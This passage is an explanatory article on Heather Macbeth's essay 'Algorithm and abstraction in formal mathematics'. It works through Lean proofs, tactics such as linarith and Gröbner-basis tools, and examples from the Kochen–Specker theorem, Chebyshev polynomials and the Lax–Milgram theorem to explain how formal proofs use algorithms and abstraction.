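# Heather Macbeth's "Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics"

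## What the essay asks and what a formal proof is

*Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* (2024) is an essay by the mathematician Heather Macbeth about how to write formal proofs. People write these proofs as code in a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians have long had opinions about what makes a prose proof good, and Macbeth asks the same question about formal proofs. If several formal proofs of the same statement all pass the check, what makes one better than the others, and would the same qualities make a prose proof good?

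Macbeth argues that good style in formal proofs differs from good style in prose in two respects. A well-written formal proof relies more on algorithms than well-written prose does. It also uses more abstraction. The author states an argument for the general kind of object it requires, then applies it to the case at hand. She supports this with five case studies.

Macbeth is a geometer who was at Fordham University in New York when she wrote the essay and has since moved to Imperial College London. She is a maintainer of Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics for Lean, a program that checks the logic of proofs. To formalise a definition, theorem or proof is to write it in such a program. According to Mathlib's list of maintainers, she has worked in this area since 2019, and she says she has contributed some 16,000 lines of code. Maintainers and reviewers moderate other people's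 submissions after Lean has checked their logic, so they must often consider what else a proof ought to be.

The essay began as a talk that Macbeth gave on 17 February 2023, the last day of *Machine Assisted Proofs*, a five-day workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. The workshop aimed for equal numbers of computer scientists and pure mathematicians. Macbeth posted the written version as a preprint on 7 May 2024. It then appeared as a fourteen-page paper (Macbeth, 2024) in the proceedings of ICMS, a conference on mathematical software held in Durham that July.

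The claim changed a little between the talk and the essay. In the talk's abstract, Macbeth (2023) presented it as a paradox that formalising a proof tends to make it "both more abstract and more computational" than the version on paper. Mathematicians tend to treat the two as alternatives, either working through the algebra or finding a general concept that makes it unnecessary. She explained that algorithms and abstractions come across as "tonal shifts" in ordinary mathematical writing, but become acceptable in a formal text because its reader can jump at once from any step to the facts behind it.

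In the 2024 abstract, Macbeth no longer mentions the paradox and writes about good style instead of what formal proofs are often like. One could test the 2023 claim by comparing the formal and printed proofs of a few hundred theorems, but the 2024 thesis depends on a judgement about which proofs are well written. Case studies can make that thesis persuasive but can't really settle it.

### A one-word proof

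*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in theory, but in practice there are far too many steps. People instead write the proof as code in a proof assistant, such as Lean or HOL Light, and the program checks every step.

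Nobody wants to type all those steps either. Authors therefore rely on tactics. A tactic is a small program that the author calls by name inside a proof, and it constructs part of the proof. Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from an example in Mathlib's documentation:

```
theorem no_such_numbers (a b c : ℚ)
    (h1 : 2*a < 3*b) (h2 : 2*c < 4*a) (h3 : 12*b < 4*c) :
    False := by
  linarith
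```

Everything before the symbol `:=` is the statement. It introduces three rational numbers (fractions, positive or negative) and three assumptions about them, labelled h1, h2 and h3. The conclusion is `False`, so the theorem is that these assumptions contradict each other. The word `by` begins the instructions for building a proof. The only instruction here is the name of a tactic for linear arithmetic.

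When Lean runs `linarith`, the tactic first moves everything to one side, which gives 2a − 3b < 0, 2c − 4a < 0 and 12b − 4c < 0. It then searches for whole numbers by which to multiply these inequalities so that the left-hand sides add up to nothing. Here 4, 2 and 1 will do:

4(2a − 3b) + 2(2c − 4a) + 1(12b − 4c) = 8a − 12b + 4c − 8a + 12b − 4c = 0.

But the same sum is a positive combination of three negative quantities, so it is also less than zero. Hence 0 < 0, which is a contradiction, and the theorem follows.

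The list 4, 2, 1 is a certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm the result without repeating the search that found it. Finding the list may take work, and by default `linarith` does this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimisation problems with linear constraints. Checking the list takes only multiplication and addition. As Mathlib's *Deriving a proof of false* explains, the tactic uses the list to build two smaller proofs, one that the sum equals zero and one that the sum is less than zero. For the first, it usually calls `ring`, another tactic, which handles algebraic identities. Together the two proofs make a proof term, a full formal derivation in Lean's underlying logic.

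The finished derivation then goes to the kernel, the small core of Lean, which does nothing except check proof terms, according to Lean's reference manual. The kernel doesn't need the simplex algorithm, because the derivation is already complete. So the search doesn't have to be reliable. Mathlib still offers an older search method for `linarith`, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time, and Mathlib's documentation warns that this method has bugs. But a faulty tactic can't produce a false theorem, provided the kernel is sound. At worst, according to Lean's manual, it produces a confusing error message.

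For rational numbers, `linarith` is also a decision procedure, an algorithm that settles every question of one precisely described kind. Given any list of linear inequalities over the rationals, it will in theory derive a contradiction exactly when there is one. This guarantee does not extend to whole numbers. For example, the equation 2n = 1 has no solution in whole numbers but has one in fractions, so a method that looks for a contradiction among fractions will not find one. People who write formal proofs have to know where a tactic's guarantee stops, and a reader who also knows this can tell from the word `linarith` that the step is linear arithmetic and needs no further idea.

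A prose author would probably have written "multiply the inequalities by 4, 2 and 1 and add". The formal proof leaves those numbers out, so readers see them only if they work them out or query Lean for more information. Much of Macbeth's argument is about whether that omission is a fault.

### What the check leaves open

The kernel checks a proof against a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one the author had in mind. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will ever compile, but Lean gives no warning about the statement itself. The kernel is also fallible.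 Lean has already had one soundness bug, the kind of error that could in principle let a false theorem through.

Macbeth sets this sort of problem aside by holding the statement fixed. She starts from a correct statement and a proof that has passed the checker.

In 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call this impressive but say the code probably has little ongoing value. They point out that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness, such as help with finding generalisations or unexpected uses. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

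Their argument is weaker where a theorem is in doubt. They concede this for OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found its prose proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version, though ugly, was useful because it convinced people that the result was right. Still, people already believe most of the mathematics they might formalise, and most of what they can gain from formalising it is a good proof.

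### Three sizes of computation

"Hand more work to algorithms" could mean several things, and Macbeth separates them by size.

Small computations fill in steps that a person finds obvious. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024), an introduction that Macbeth co-wrote, gives an example. Let f be a linear map, and let x and y be vectors that f rescales by factors μ and ν. Then f(ax + by) = aμx + bνy, which a mathematician would write down without comment. Spelling it out in Lean takes five rewriting steps: one to split f over the sum, two to pull out the numbers a and b, and two to replace f(x) and f(y) by what they equal. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies expressions using a large database of known equations, does all five at once. Such automation lets a formal proof have roughly the same level of detail as a prose proof. This makes the proof much easier to write,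 but it doesn't change the style of argument.

Large computations are those in theorems whose published proofs already depend on a program. The famous example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. Its proof covers far more configurations than anyone would check by hand. Another example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. According to Hales, who proved it, formalising the proof took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Here too, the same work is left to a computer in both the formal and the printed proof.

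Macbeth's subject is the mid-sized computations in between, which a person could write out in a few lines or a few paragraphs. In a printed proof, the author generally does write them out. Suppose the example above had a dozen inequalities in eight unknowns. A prose author would need perhaps half a page to show how they combine, and readers would expect to see it. The Lean proof could still be the single word `linarith`. This middle range is where the two kinds of text differ in how much they show, and where an author has a real choice about what to put on the page.

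It is hard to say how much of mathematics falls in this range, but Macbeth thinks a lot does. She told Quanta Magazine, for *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), that even in the proofs of research mathematics "there's still a lot in there that is actually computation". She has found that when tactics package those parts, mathematicians can give more attention to higher-level description and understanding. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, is uneasy about such trade-offs. He said in the same article that his own understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty".

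His objection is partly about what people learn by doing a calculation, whereas the essay is about what they should then show a reader. A mathematician can do all the algebra by hand and still leave it out of the Lean file. The objection would be stronger if the tactic became the only way anyone did the algebra.

### How far the claim goes

Macbeth acknowledges that her account is subjective. She is reporting a taste and trying to give reasons for it, and even the line between small and mid-sized computations depends on the reader. A first-year student, for example, might want to see all five of those rewriting steps.

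Her examples also come mostly from Mathlib. This is a significant limitation because Mathlib has house rules and a review process, so a style that suits it could partly reflect its reviewers' habits. But according to Hales, Mathlib had over 700 contributors and 2.5 million lines of code by October 2026, and Lean, the language it is written in, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Anyone who wants to know what people experienced in writing formal proofs like would have to look there anyway.

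She also leaves aside how to organise a whole theory, and considers one statement and the ways to prove it. A definition in Mathlib illustrates what this excludes. Vectors are linearly independent when the only combination of them that equals zero is the one whose coefficients are all zero, and in 2017 Johannes Hölzl wrote more or less that into the library. In 2019 Alexander Bentkamp replaced it with a more abstract version, which says that the map taking a list of coefficients to the matching combination of vectors sends only zero to zero. The two definitions express the same idea, but the choice between them affects how people write every later proof that uses the definition. Such a choice may matter more to a library than the style of any single proof.

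Finally, Macbeth argues about which steps of a proof authors *should* delegate to an algorithm, and she proves no theorem about which steps they *can*. An example of such a theorem is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The guarantee that comes with `linarith` is a positive result of this kind, since it identifies a class of problems that a machine can always settle. When Macbeth recommends leaving a step to an algorithm, she means that the proof reads better that way, and when she leaves a step to the human author, she isn't predicting that a machine would fail at it. AI systems that write entire proofs are therefore no counterexample to her thesis. It can be applied to their proofs too, as Macbeth (2025) did in a talk whose slides cite the essay.

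## Handing mid-sized calculations to algorithms

In *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, Macbeth argues that a pleasing formal proof has "a short and simple recipe", where the recipe is the list of steps the author tells the computer to carry out. She warns that this is different from the proof itself being short and simple. For example, the recipe `linarith` is a single word, even when the tactic builds a long derivation for the kernel.

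Macbeth borrows the word "recipe" from Paul Halmos, who in a 1970 guide to mathematical writing urged authors to give readers a "recipe for action". On paper, authors usually carry out the steps as they describe them, so the recipe and the proof are about the same length. In a proof assistant, their lengths can differ greatly, and an author who no longer does the steps by hand can choose different ones. Macbeth quotes the team that formalised the Kepler conjecture, who used computer calculation freely where the original proof had used it as a last resort, and could automate or drop many laborious lemmas.

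Besides being short, a good recipe has to let readers see what the computer will do and why it is likely to work. "Go through every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first that works" is a short recipe for any provable theorem, but nobody learns anything from it. Macbeth's three computational examples vary in how much they let readers see.

### Three fractions that add up to one

The simplest example comes from the classification of the 17 wallpaper groups, the possible symmetry types of a repeating flat pattern. Some patterns have no reflections but have three kinds of rotation centre, where turns of 1/p, 1/q and 1/r of a full circle, respectively, leave the pattern unchanged. The classification needs a lemma about these whole numbers: if 2 ≤ p ≤ q ≤ r and 1/p + 1/q + 1/r = 1, then (p, q, r) is (3, 3, 3), (2, 4, 4) or (2, 3, 6).

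Macbeth takes her prose proof from a textbook by Conway, Burgiel and Goodman-Strauss. The fractions 1/p, 1/q and 1/r average 1/3. If they all equal 1/3, then (p, q, r) is (3, 3, 3). Otherwise p must be 2, and the other two fractions average 1/4. Either both equal 1/4, which gives (2, 4, 4), or q must be 3, so r is 6. The reader has to supply the reason for each "must". In the case of p, the largest fraction has to exceed the average, so p is less than 3.

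Macbeth and Anne Baanen wrote the Lean version, which starts from three facts:

- 1/3 ≤ 1/p ≤ 1/2, because 1/p is the largest of three fractions that add up to 1, and p is at least 2.
- ½(1 − 1/p) ≤ 1/q < 1/2, because 1/q is at least half of what 1/p leaves over, and two fractions of 1/2 would leave nothing for 1/r.
- 1/r = 1 − 1/p − 1/q.

The recipe is to try every p that the first fact allows, then every q that the second allows, and calculate r from the third. The first fact allows p = 2 and p = 3. If p = 2, then 1/q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, so q is 3 or 4 and r is 6 or 4. If p = 3, then 1/q is at least 1/3, so q = 3 and r = 3.

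With only three solutions, the recipe saves nothing, and the textbook proof is arguably nicer. But four such fractions can add up to 1 in 14 ways, and five can in 147, so a proof that displays every case soon becomes unreadable. The recipe grows by only one line for each added fraction. Readers can also tell before running it that it will finish, since each fact leaves finitely many values to try.

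### Colouring 33 vectors

The Kochen–Specker theorem comes from quantum mechanics. For certain particles, measuring the size of the spin in three perpendicular directions always gives 1, 1 and 0 in some order. Kochen and Specker proved in 1967 that it is impossible to assign results to all directions in advance so that this pattern always holds. Macbeth's version states that the nonzero vectors in three-dimensional space cannot all be coloured green or red so that any three mutually perpendicular vectors include exactly one green.

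A finite set of vectors is enough to produce a contradiction. The original proof used 117, and Asher Peres (1991), in *Two simple proofs of the Kochen-Specker theorem*, reduced this to 33. His argument uses the rules that a vector perpendicular to a green one must be red, and that a vector perpendicular to two mutually perpendicular red ones must be green.

Before applying them, Peres uses symmetry to fix some colours. One of the three axes must be green, and he takes it to be the z-axis, so (0, 0, 1) is green and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are red. Exactly one of (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) is green, and reversing the x-axis exchanges them, so he can assume that (1, 0, 1) is green. In the same way, reversing the y-axis lets him assume that (0, 1, 1) is green and (0, −1, 1) is red. Finally, exactly one of (1, −1, √2) and (−1, 1, √2) is green, and exchanging x and y lets him assume it is the first.

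The two rules do the rest. Writing s for √2, one chain of deductions runs as follows:

| Vectors | Colour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0, s, 1) and (s, 0, −1) | red | both are perpendicular to the green (1, −1, s) |
| (0, −1, s) and (1, 0, s) | green | the first is perpendicular to the reds (1, 0, 0) and (0, s, 1), the second to the reds (0, 1, 0) and (s, 0, −1) |
| (1, s, 1) and (s, −1, −1) | red | each is perpendicular to a green in the row above |
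| (1, −s, 1) and (s, 1, 1) | green | the first is perpendicular to the reds (−1, 0, 1) and (1, s, 1), the second to the reds (0, −1, 1) and (s, −1, −1) |
| (0, 1, s) and (1, 0, −s) | red | each is perpendicular to a green in the row above |
| (0, s, −1) and (s, 0, 1) | green | the first is perpendicular to the reds (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, s), the second to the reds (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −s) |
| (1, 1, s) and (1, 1, −s) | red | each is perpendicular to a green in the row above |

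But (1, −1, 0) is also red, because it is perpendicular to (0, 0, 1). It forms a perpendicular triple with the two vectors in the last row, and that triple has no green vector.

John Harrison's 2005 proof in HOL Light uses the same 33 vectors but does not use the symmetry. The program picks an uncoloured vector and tries both colours. In each case it applies the two rules until they yield nothing new. If it reaches a contradiction, it stops searching that branch. Otherwise it picks another vector and repeats. Every branch ends in a contradiction. There are about 8.6 billion ways to colour 33 vectors, but the rules eliminate nearly all of them early, and the search took about a minute on Harrison's computer.

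In *Formalizing an analytic proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, Harrison defends this choice as simpler for a theorem prover. Macbeth thinks it is also better style. She regards both proofs as search algorithms, and Peres's symmetry steps as elaborate optimisations that make the search short enough for a person to read. But at each symmetry step, the reader must check that the new assumption doesn't disturb the earlier ones. For example, exchanging x and y also exchanges (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which is harmless only because both are already green. A reader of Harrison's proof needs to understand only two rules and a case split.

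Harrison's recipe doesn't show why every branch fails, but the table above doesn't explain much either, and Macbeth says Peres's own chain doesn't appear to contain any particular insight. She also cites Georges Gonthier and colleagues, who formalised the odd order theorem in group theory. They replaced a detailed case analysis with a call to a decision procedure and found the result "intellectually more satisfying".

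Symmetry matters more to someone who wants a better set of vectors. *Simplest Kochen-Specker Set* (2025) presents a set that is more symmetrical than earlier ones and easier to prove uncolourable. It needs only 14 perpendicular triples, down from the previous record of 16. Running Harrison's search on the old vectors would not help much in finding such a set. Macbeth's preference is reasonable for a reader who wants to be convinced that a given statement is true, but less so for one who hopes to improve on it.

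Harrison also had a reservation about brute force. Laurent Théry and Guillaume Hanrot had proved in the proof assistant Coq that addition of points on an elliptic curve is associative, using algebraic computations at the edge of what was feasible. A more natural proof existed, but it needed a large body of geometry that Harrison thought was many years from being formalised. He found it "slightly depressing" that people might have to formalise "hacky" proofs because too few were building the general theory. So a proof may rely on computation because that is the clearest method, or because the library lacks the theory needed for a better one.

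### A product of Chebyshev polynomials

Macbeth's last computational example is algebra. The Chebyshev polynomials start with T(0) = 1 and T(1) = x, and each later one comes from the two before it by the recurrence T(n+2) = 2x·T(n+1) − T(n). The lemma is that, for all natural numbers m and k,

2·T(m)·T(m+k) = T(2m+k) + T(k).

At x = 2 the polynomials take the values 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362. For m = 2 and k = 1 the left side is 2·7·26 = 364, and the right side is 362 + 2.

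Trigonometry gives one proof of this formula, but an algebraic proof works over any commutative ring and needs less of the library. According to Mathlib's *multiplication of Chebyshev polynomials*, which added the formula, the change also gave a direct proof of another identity, so the file no longer had to import trigonometry.

The algebraic proof is by induction on m. One assumes the formula for m and m+1, for every k, and proves it for m+2. Mathematicians usually write this step as a chain of equalities:

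```
2·T(m+2)·T(m+k+2)
  = 2·[2x·T(m+1) − T(m)]·T(m+k+2)
  = 2x·[2·T(m+1)·T(m+k+2)] − 2·T(m)·T(m+k+2)
  = 2x·[T(2m+k+3) + T(k+1)] − [T(2m+k+2) + T(k+2)]
  = [2x·T(2m+k+3) − T(2m+k+2)] + [2x·T(k+1) − T(k+2)]
  = T(2m+k+4) + T(k)
```

Halmos disliked such proofs because they show the result of each step and leave readers to guess the reasoning behind it. The third equality, for instance, uses both inductive hypotheses at once, with different values in place of k, but the proof doesn't cite either.

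Macbeth's alternative is to list the facts and leave the algebra to a Gröbner basis computation. This is an algorithm that decides whether one polynomial is a combination of given polynomials, with polynomial coefficients. Each fact goes in as its left side minus its right side, which is zero:

| Name | Left side minus right side | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2·T(m+1)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+3) − T(k+1) | hypothesis for m+1, with k+1 in place of k |
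| H2 | 2·T(m)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+2) − T(k+2) | hypothesis for m, with k+2 in place of k |
| R1 | T(m+2) − 2x·T(m+1) + T(m) | recurrence for T(m+2) |
| R2 | T(2m+k+4) − 2x·T(2m+k+3) + T(2m+k+2) | recurrence for T(2m+k+4) |
| R3 | T(k+2) − 2x·T(k+1) + T(k) | recurrence for T(k+2) |

The goal, in the same form, is to show that 2·T(m+2)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+4) − T(k) is zero. A suitable combination is

goal = 2·T(m+k+2)·R1 + 2x·H1 − H2 − R2 − R3.

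To check it, we expand the first term, which gives the product in the goal and two unwanted products, −4x·T(m+1)·T(m+k+2) and 2·T(m)·T(m+k+2). Adding 2x·H1 cancels the first unwanted product, and subtracting H2 cancels the second. Besides the wanted product, this leaves −2x·T(2m+k+3) − 2x·T(k+1) + T(2m+k+2) + T(k+2). Subtracting R2 and R3 replaces these four terms with −T(2m+k+4) − T(k), as required.

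Macbeth's version leaves this combination out. It keeps the five facts, including the proof's one real choice, which is to use k+1 in one hypothesis and k+2 in the other. Those values make T(m+k+2) appear in both hypotheses and the goal. She notes that handing over the algebra would be tedious on paper because someone would have to enter 11 variables and six polynomials into another program. In Lean, the problem is already in electronic form.

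Macbeth's comparison is a little unfair to the chain of equalities. An author could note beside each equals sign the fact that justifies it, which would answer Halmos and still let readers check every line by eye. For five lines of algebra, that might well be the clearest proof, though her case is stronger for longer calculations.

The choice of k+1 and k+2 also depends on the wording of the lemma. Mathlib's *Chebyshev polynomials* now gives the formula for all integers, as 2·T(m)·T(k) = T(m+k) + T(m−k). The old version follows by putting m+k in place of k, since T(−k) = T(k). Induction on m proves this better statement with the same k throughout, so the proof no longer needs the clever choice that the better proof of the old version was meant to display.

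### What the tactics leave on the page

A Gröbner basis computation can be understood as completing a set of replacement rules. The Lean Language Reference, under *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)*, gives the example of turning xy + x − 2 = 0 into the rule "replace xy by −x + 2". Similarly, the equations x + y = 0 and xy = 1 give the rules "replace x by −y" and "replace xy by 1". Applied to xy, the first rule gives −y² and the second gives 1, so y² + 1 must also be zero, and the algorithm adds the rule "replace y² by −1". It continues until such conflicts stop producing new rules. A polynomial is then a combination of the original ones exactly when the rules reduce it to zero.

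Like `linarith`, the method has limits. For example, if x is a rational number and x² = 0, then x = 0. Looking for a combination won't prove this, because x is not a polynomial multiple of x².

When Macbeth wrote the essay, Lean users did these computations with `polyrith`, a tactic that Dhruv Bhatia and Rob Lewis had created in 2022. It sent the problem over the internet to a server running the algebra system Sage. If Sage found coefficients, `polyrith` suggested a replacement line that used another tactic, `linear_combination`. That tactic doesn't search. The author supplies the coefficients, and the tactic checks that the combination gives the goal. For the Chebyshev step, apart from some tidying of indices, the line would be:

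```
linear_combination 2 * T (m+k+2) * R1 + 2 * x * H1 - H2 - R2 - R3
```

This is a certificate, so a file written this way hides less than the proof in Macbeth's essay.

The certificates also kept proofs working after the Sage server shut down. Mathlib's *polyrith Tactic* lists the tactic as no longer supported. In a discussion started by Irving (2025), *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?*, Kevin Buzzard said that requests, possibly from AI models, had overwhelmed the server. He also pointed out that the suggested `linear_combination` lines work without the server, so authors who had pasted them in had nothing to repair.

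Lean 4.24.0 added its own tactic, `grobner` (Morrison, 2025, *cutsat and grobner macro frontends to grind #29468*). It can close the same kind of goal but can't suggest a `linear_combination` line. A proof that ends in `grobner` is therefore closer to Macbeth's ideal recipe, but a reader who wants the coefficients has to find them another way.

Two groups have built replacements that do produce certificates. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*, use Sage or another algebra system, SymPy, and both can run on the author's own computer. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues, in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, use a third system, Macaulay2. They had no example yet where their tactic succeeds but `grind`, the general tactic behind `grobner`, fails.

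Certificates stop helping when they get too big. Wang (2026), in *Do better than `grind`/`grobner`*, asked for help with a lemma whose coefficients took up several hundred kilobytes, more than Lean could check. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, tried `grobner`, which used more than 128 gigabytes of memory before the program crashed. Ballard and colleagues report that Macaulay2 finds the certificate by division in a few seconds, but one of the coefficients has 16,024 terms, which makes the certificate hard to check. Wang finally proved the lemma with `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code instead of the kernel's checking. This calculation is larger than the mid-sized ones Macbeth has in mind, since nobody would have written it out on paper.

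### Losing the details

Some mathematicians worry that they would lose understanding if they handed such work to algorithms. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine that there would be a "divorce between rigor on the paper and rigor in your head". He dislikes not understanding the details and said he would have to make peace with that. Granville made the related point that abstraction works best for people "who also understand the practical".

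Macbeth's view that much of this work is really computation partly answers the worry about missing detail. In the Chebyshev proof a reader loses five coefficients, and in the Kochen–Specker proof a list of failed branches. Someone who knows the algorithm knows what kind of detail is missing and could reconstruct it. The worry is more serious when an AI system supplies a whole lemma, because the reader can't infer the method from the system's name.

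Hidden details cause more trouble when a tactic fails. Wang found `grind` too "blackboxy" to work out what had gone wrong. The number theorist David Loeffler has a similar complaint about `field_simp`, which simplifies expressions containing division and may need a proof that some quantity isn't zero. He sometimes adds unproved assumptions until it works, then deletes them one at a time to see which ones it needed.

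### Speed and upkeep

Loeffler made that complaint in a debate about whether Mathlib should prefer automated proofs. He had been reviewing a proof of about 20 lines that called `field_simp` four times and `nlinarith`, a relative of `linarith` for nonlinear inequalities, four times (Loeffler 2024, *To automate or not to automate?*). It took 4–5 seconds to compile, and short handwritten arguments could cut this to half a second. But his first handwritten version broke overnight because someone renamed a lemma it used.

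Morrison answered that `field_simp` should be fixed and the proofs left alone. Others agreed that when a tactic is slow, it is better to improve it than to write longer proofs. Loeffler concluded that, at least in the outer parts of the library, people preferred automation unless it slowed a proof down badly, perhaps by more than a factor of two. Jannis Limperg, who develops automation for Lean, thought even that limit was strict and said that users of other proof assistants tolerate much bigger slowdowns.

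Macbeth also took part, and was more moderate than her essay might suggest. She said she felt "a bit guilty" about using `linarith` where anyone could see the right combination. For example, adding a < b and b < c gives a < c. She proposed extending `linear_combination` to inequalities so that authors could write such combinations explicitly, and later did so. She has also worked on `positivity`, which proves that expressions are positive, and on a new version of `field_simp`. These tools are fairly small and have a clear purpose, so a reader can usually tell what each one contributes.

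Eric Wieser raised a different problem in Loeffler's discussion. A proof about division that used `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, could not at that time be generalised to semifields, which are number systems with division but not necessarily subtraction. The handwritten steps might have worked in semifields unchanged. Macbeth's two recommendations conflict here, because handing a step to an algorithm can restrict a proof to a less general setting than the argument needs.

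## Using more abstraction, and why it interrupts the reader less

Wieser's complaint about `norm_num` assumes that a proof should be as general as its argument allows, and mathematicians disagree about that. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The same argument works for multiples of 7 and for polynomials that are multiples of x² + 1. An author could prove the statement for even numbers and let readers notice that the argument generalizes, or prove it once for multiples of any element of any commutative ring, which is roughly any system with ordinary addition, subtraction and multiplication.

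In *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, Macbeth takes the two sides of this disagreement from Halmos and Bourbaki. Bourbaki, a secret society of mathematicians founded in France in the 1930s, wanted to state every argument in its proper generality, and its textbooks avoid examples and calculations in favour of the most general statements. Halmos let the writer leave the generalisation to the reader. For formal proofs, Macbeth is closer to Bourbaki, though she wants the calculations too. Hales had already argued in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that people who write formal proofs had taken over Bourbaki's role, partly because they take such care over the right level of generality.

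In prose, abstraction creates two difficulties for readers. The general concept is hard to take in, especially if they have never met it and may not need it again. They also can't be sure that it applies. If an author says an argument works in any commutative ring, readers have to check that polynomials form one, or trust the author.

A proof assistant nearly removes the second burden. Lean can't apply a lemma about rings to polynomials without a proof that polynomials form a ring. But it doesn't make the idea of a ring easier to understand.

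*Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) lists several ways in which prose leaves readers unsure whether a result applies. Authors omit assumptions that everyone in their field makes, or use words whose meaning has changed. They also cite "the proof of" a lemma when the proof shows more than the lemma states. Nobody can do that in Lean, where later proofs can use a lemma's statement but not the details of its proof, so an author who needs the stronger result has to state it separately.

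This means Halmos's approach takes more work in a formal library. A human reader can adapt the argument about even numbers to multiples of 7 on the spot, but Lean can't apply a lemma about even numbers to anything else. So some of Mathlib's abstraction is there for practical reasons, regardless of its contributors' taste.

A definition can still be wrong, just as the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem was. Commelin and Topaz led the liquid tensor experiment, which formalised a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem is that certain groups, written Ext, are zero, which would be trivial if someone had defined Ext to be always zero. The team therefore supplied examples, including one where Ext is correctly nonzero, so that readers could compare the definitions with what they already knew.

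### The Lax–Milgram theorem

The Lax–Milgram theorem is a standard way to prove that certain differential equations have solutions, such as the equation for the steady temperature inside a heated object. It is about a Hilbert space, a space of vectors, often infinite-dimensional, that has lengths and angles and no gaps. "No gaps" means that if the terms of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence converges to a vector in the space. Let A be a continuous linear operator on this space, and suppose that for some fixed c > 0,

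⟨Au, u⟩ ≥ c|u|² for every vector u,

where ⟨Au, u⟩ is the inner product of Au with u. Then for every vector w, the equation Au = w has exactly one solution. (Textbooks usually state the theorem for bilinear forms, which comes to the same thing.)

For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) sends u = (x, y) to (2x + y, −x + 2y). Then ⟨Au, u⟩ = 2x² + xy − xy + 2y² = 2|u|², so the condition holds with c = 2.

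The proof first turns the condition into a statement about lengths. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so c|u|² ≤ ⟨Au, u⟩ ≤ |Au|·|u|, and therefore |Au| ≥ c|u|. In the example, |Au|² = (2x + y)² + (−x + 2y)² = 5|u|², so |Au| = √5·|u|, which is at least 2|u|.

Macbeth compares two versions of the next step, which shows that A is injective and has closed range. A is injective if it never sends two different vectors to the same vector. The range is the set of all vectors Au, and it is closed if every limit of vectors in the range is also in the range.

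In two dimensions the range of a linear operator is always closed, but in infinitely many dimensions it may not be. For example, take the space of sequences whose squared terms have a finite sum, and let an operator send (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (x₁, x₂/2, x₃/3, …). It sends (1, 0, 0, …), (1, 1, 0, …), (1, 1, 1, 0, …) and so on to vectors that approach (1, 1/2, 1/3, …). Only (1, 1, 1, …) could go to that limit, and it isn't in the space because its squared terms have an infinite sum. The operator shrinks later coordinates by increasingly large factors, so no single c works for it.

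The usual prose proof uses sequences. If Au = Av, then c|u − v| ≤ |Au − Av| = 0, so u = v and A is injective. To show that the range is closed, suppose that Au₁, Au₂, Au₃, … converge to w. Then they get arbitrarily close to one another. Since |uₙ − uₘ| ≤ |Auₙ − Auₘ|/c, the vectors uₙ also get arbitrarily close to one another, and they converge to some u because the space is complete. A is continuous, so the vectors Auₙ converge to Au. Hence w = Au, which is in the range.

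The rest of the proof is short. If w is perpendicular to the range of A, then c|w|² ≤ ⟨Aw, w⟩ = 0, so w is zero. Since the range is closed and only zero is perpendicular to it, the range is the whole space.

Instead of sequences, the formal version uses the fact that A is antilipschitz, which means that A shrinks distances by at most a fixed factor. It then cites two general lemmas, that antilipschitz maps are injective and that a continuous antilipschitz map has closed range if its domain has no gaps. Neither lemma involves inner products or linearity, so a reader learns that this step doesn't depend on them.

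The formal author also doesn't have to do this work, because it was already done as part of the library's proof of the contraction mapping theorem. The theorem says that if a map f on a space without gaps reduces all distances to at most k times what they were, for some k < 1, then f leaves exactly one point where it is. Suppose f is such a map on the real numbers. When x changes by some distance, f(x) changes by at most k times that distance, so x − f(x) changes by at least (1 − k) times that distance, which makes x − f(x) antilipschitz. For example, f(x) = x/2 + 3 leaves 6 where it is, and x − f(x) is x/2 − 3, which exactly halves distances.

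In a textbook, the abstract version would probably be worse, because the author would have to define a new term and prove two lemmas to replace a few lines about sequences. In Mathlib the term and the lemmas already exist, and readers who wonder why a lemma holds can jump to its proof. I think this is the better of Macbeth's two examples, because the new concept takes only one line to define.

### Smooth vector bundles

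Her other example needs a harder concept, the smooth manifold. A manifold is a space that looks flat near each point. The Earth's surface is one, since an atlas can cover it with flat maps, which geometers call charts. Where two charts overlap, a rule converts positions on one into positions on the other. The manifold is smooth if all these rules are smooth, meaning that they can be differentiated any number of times.

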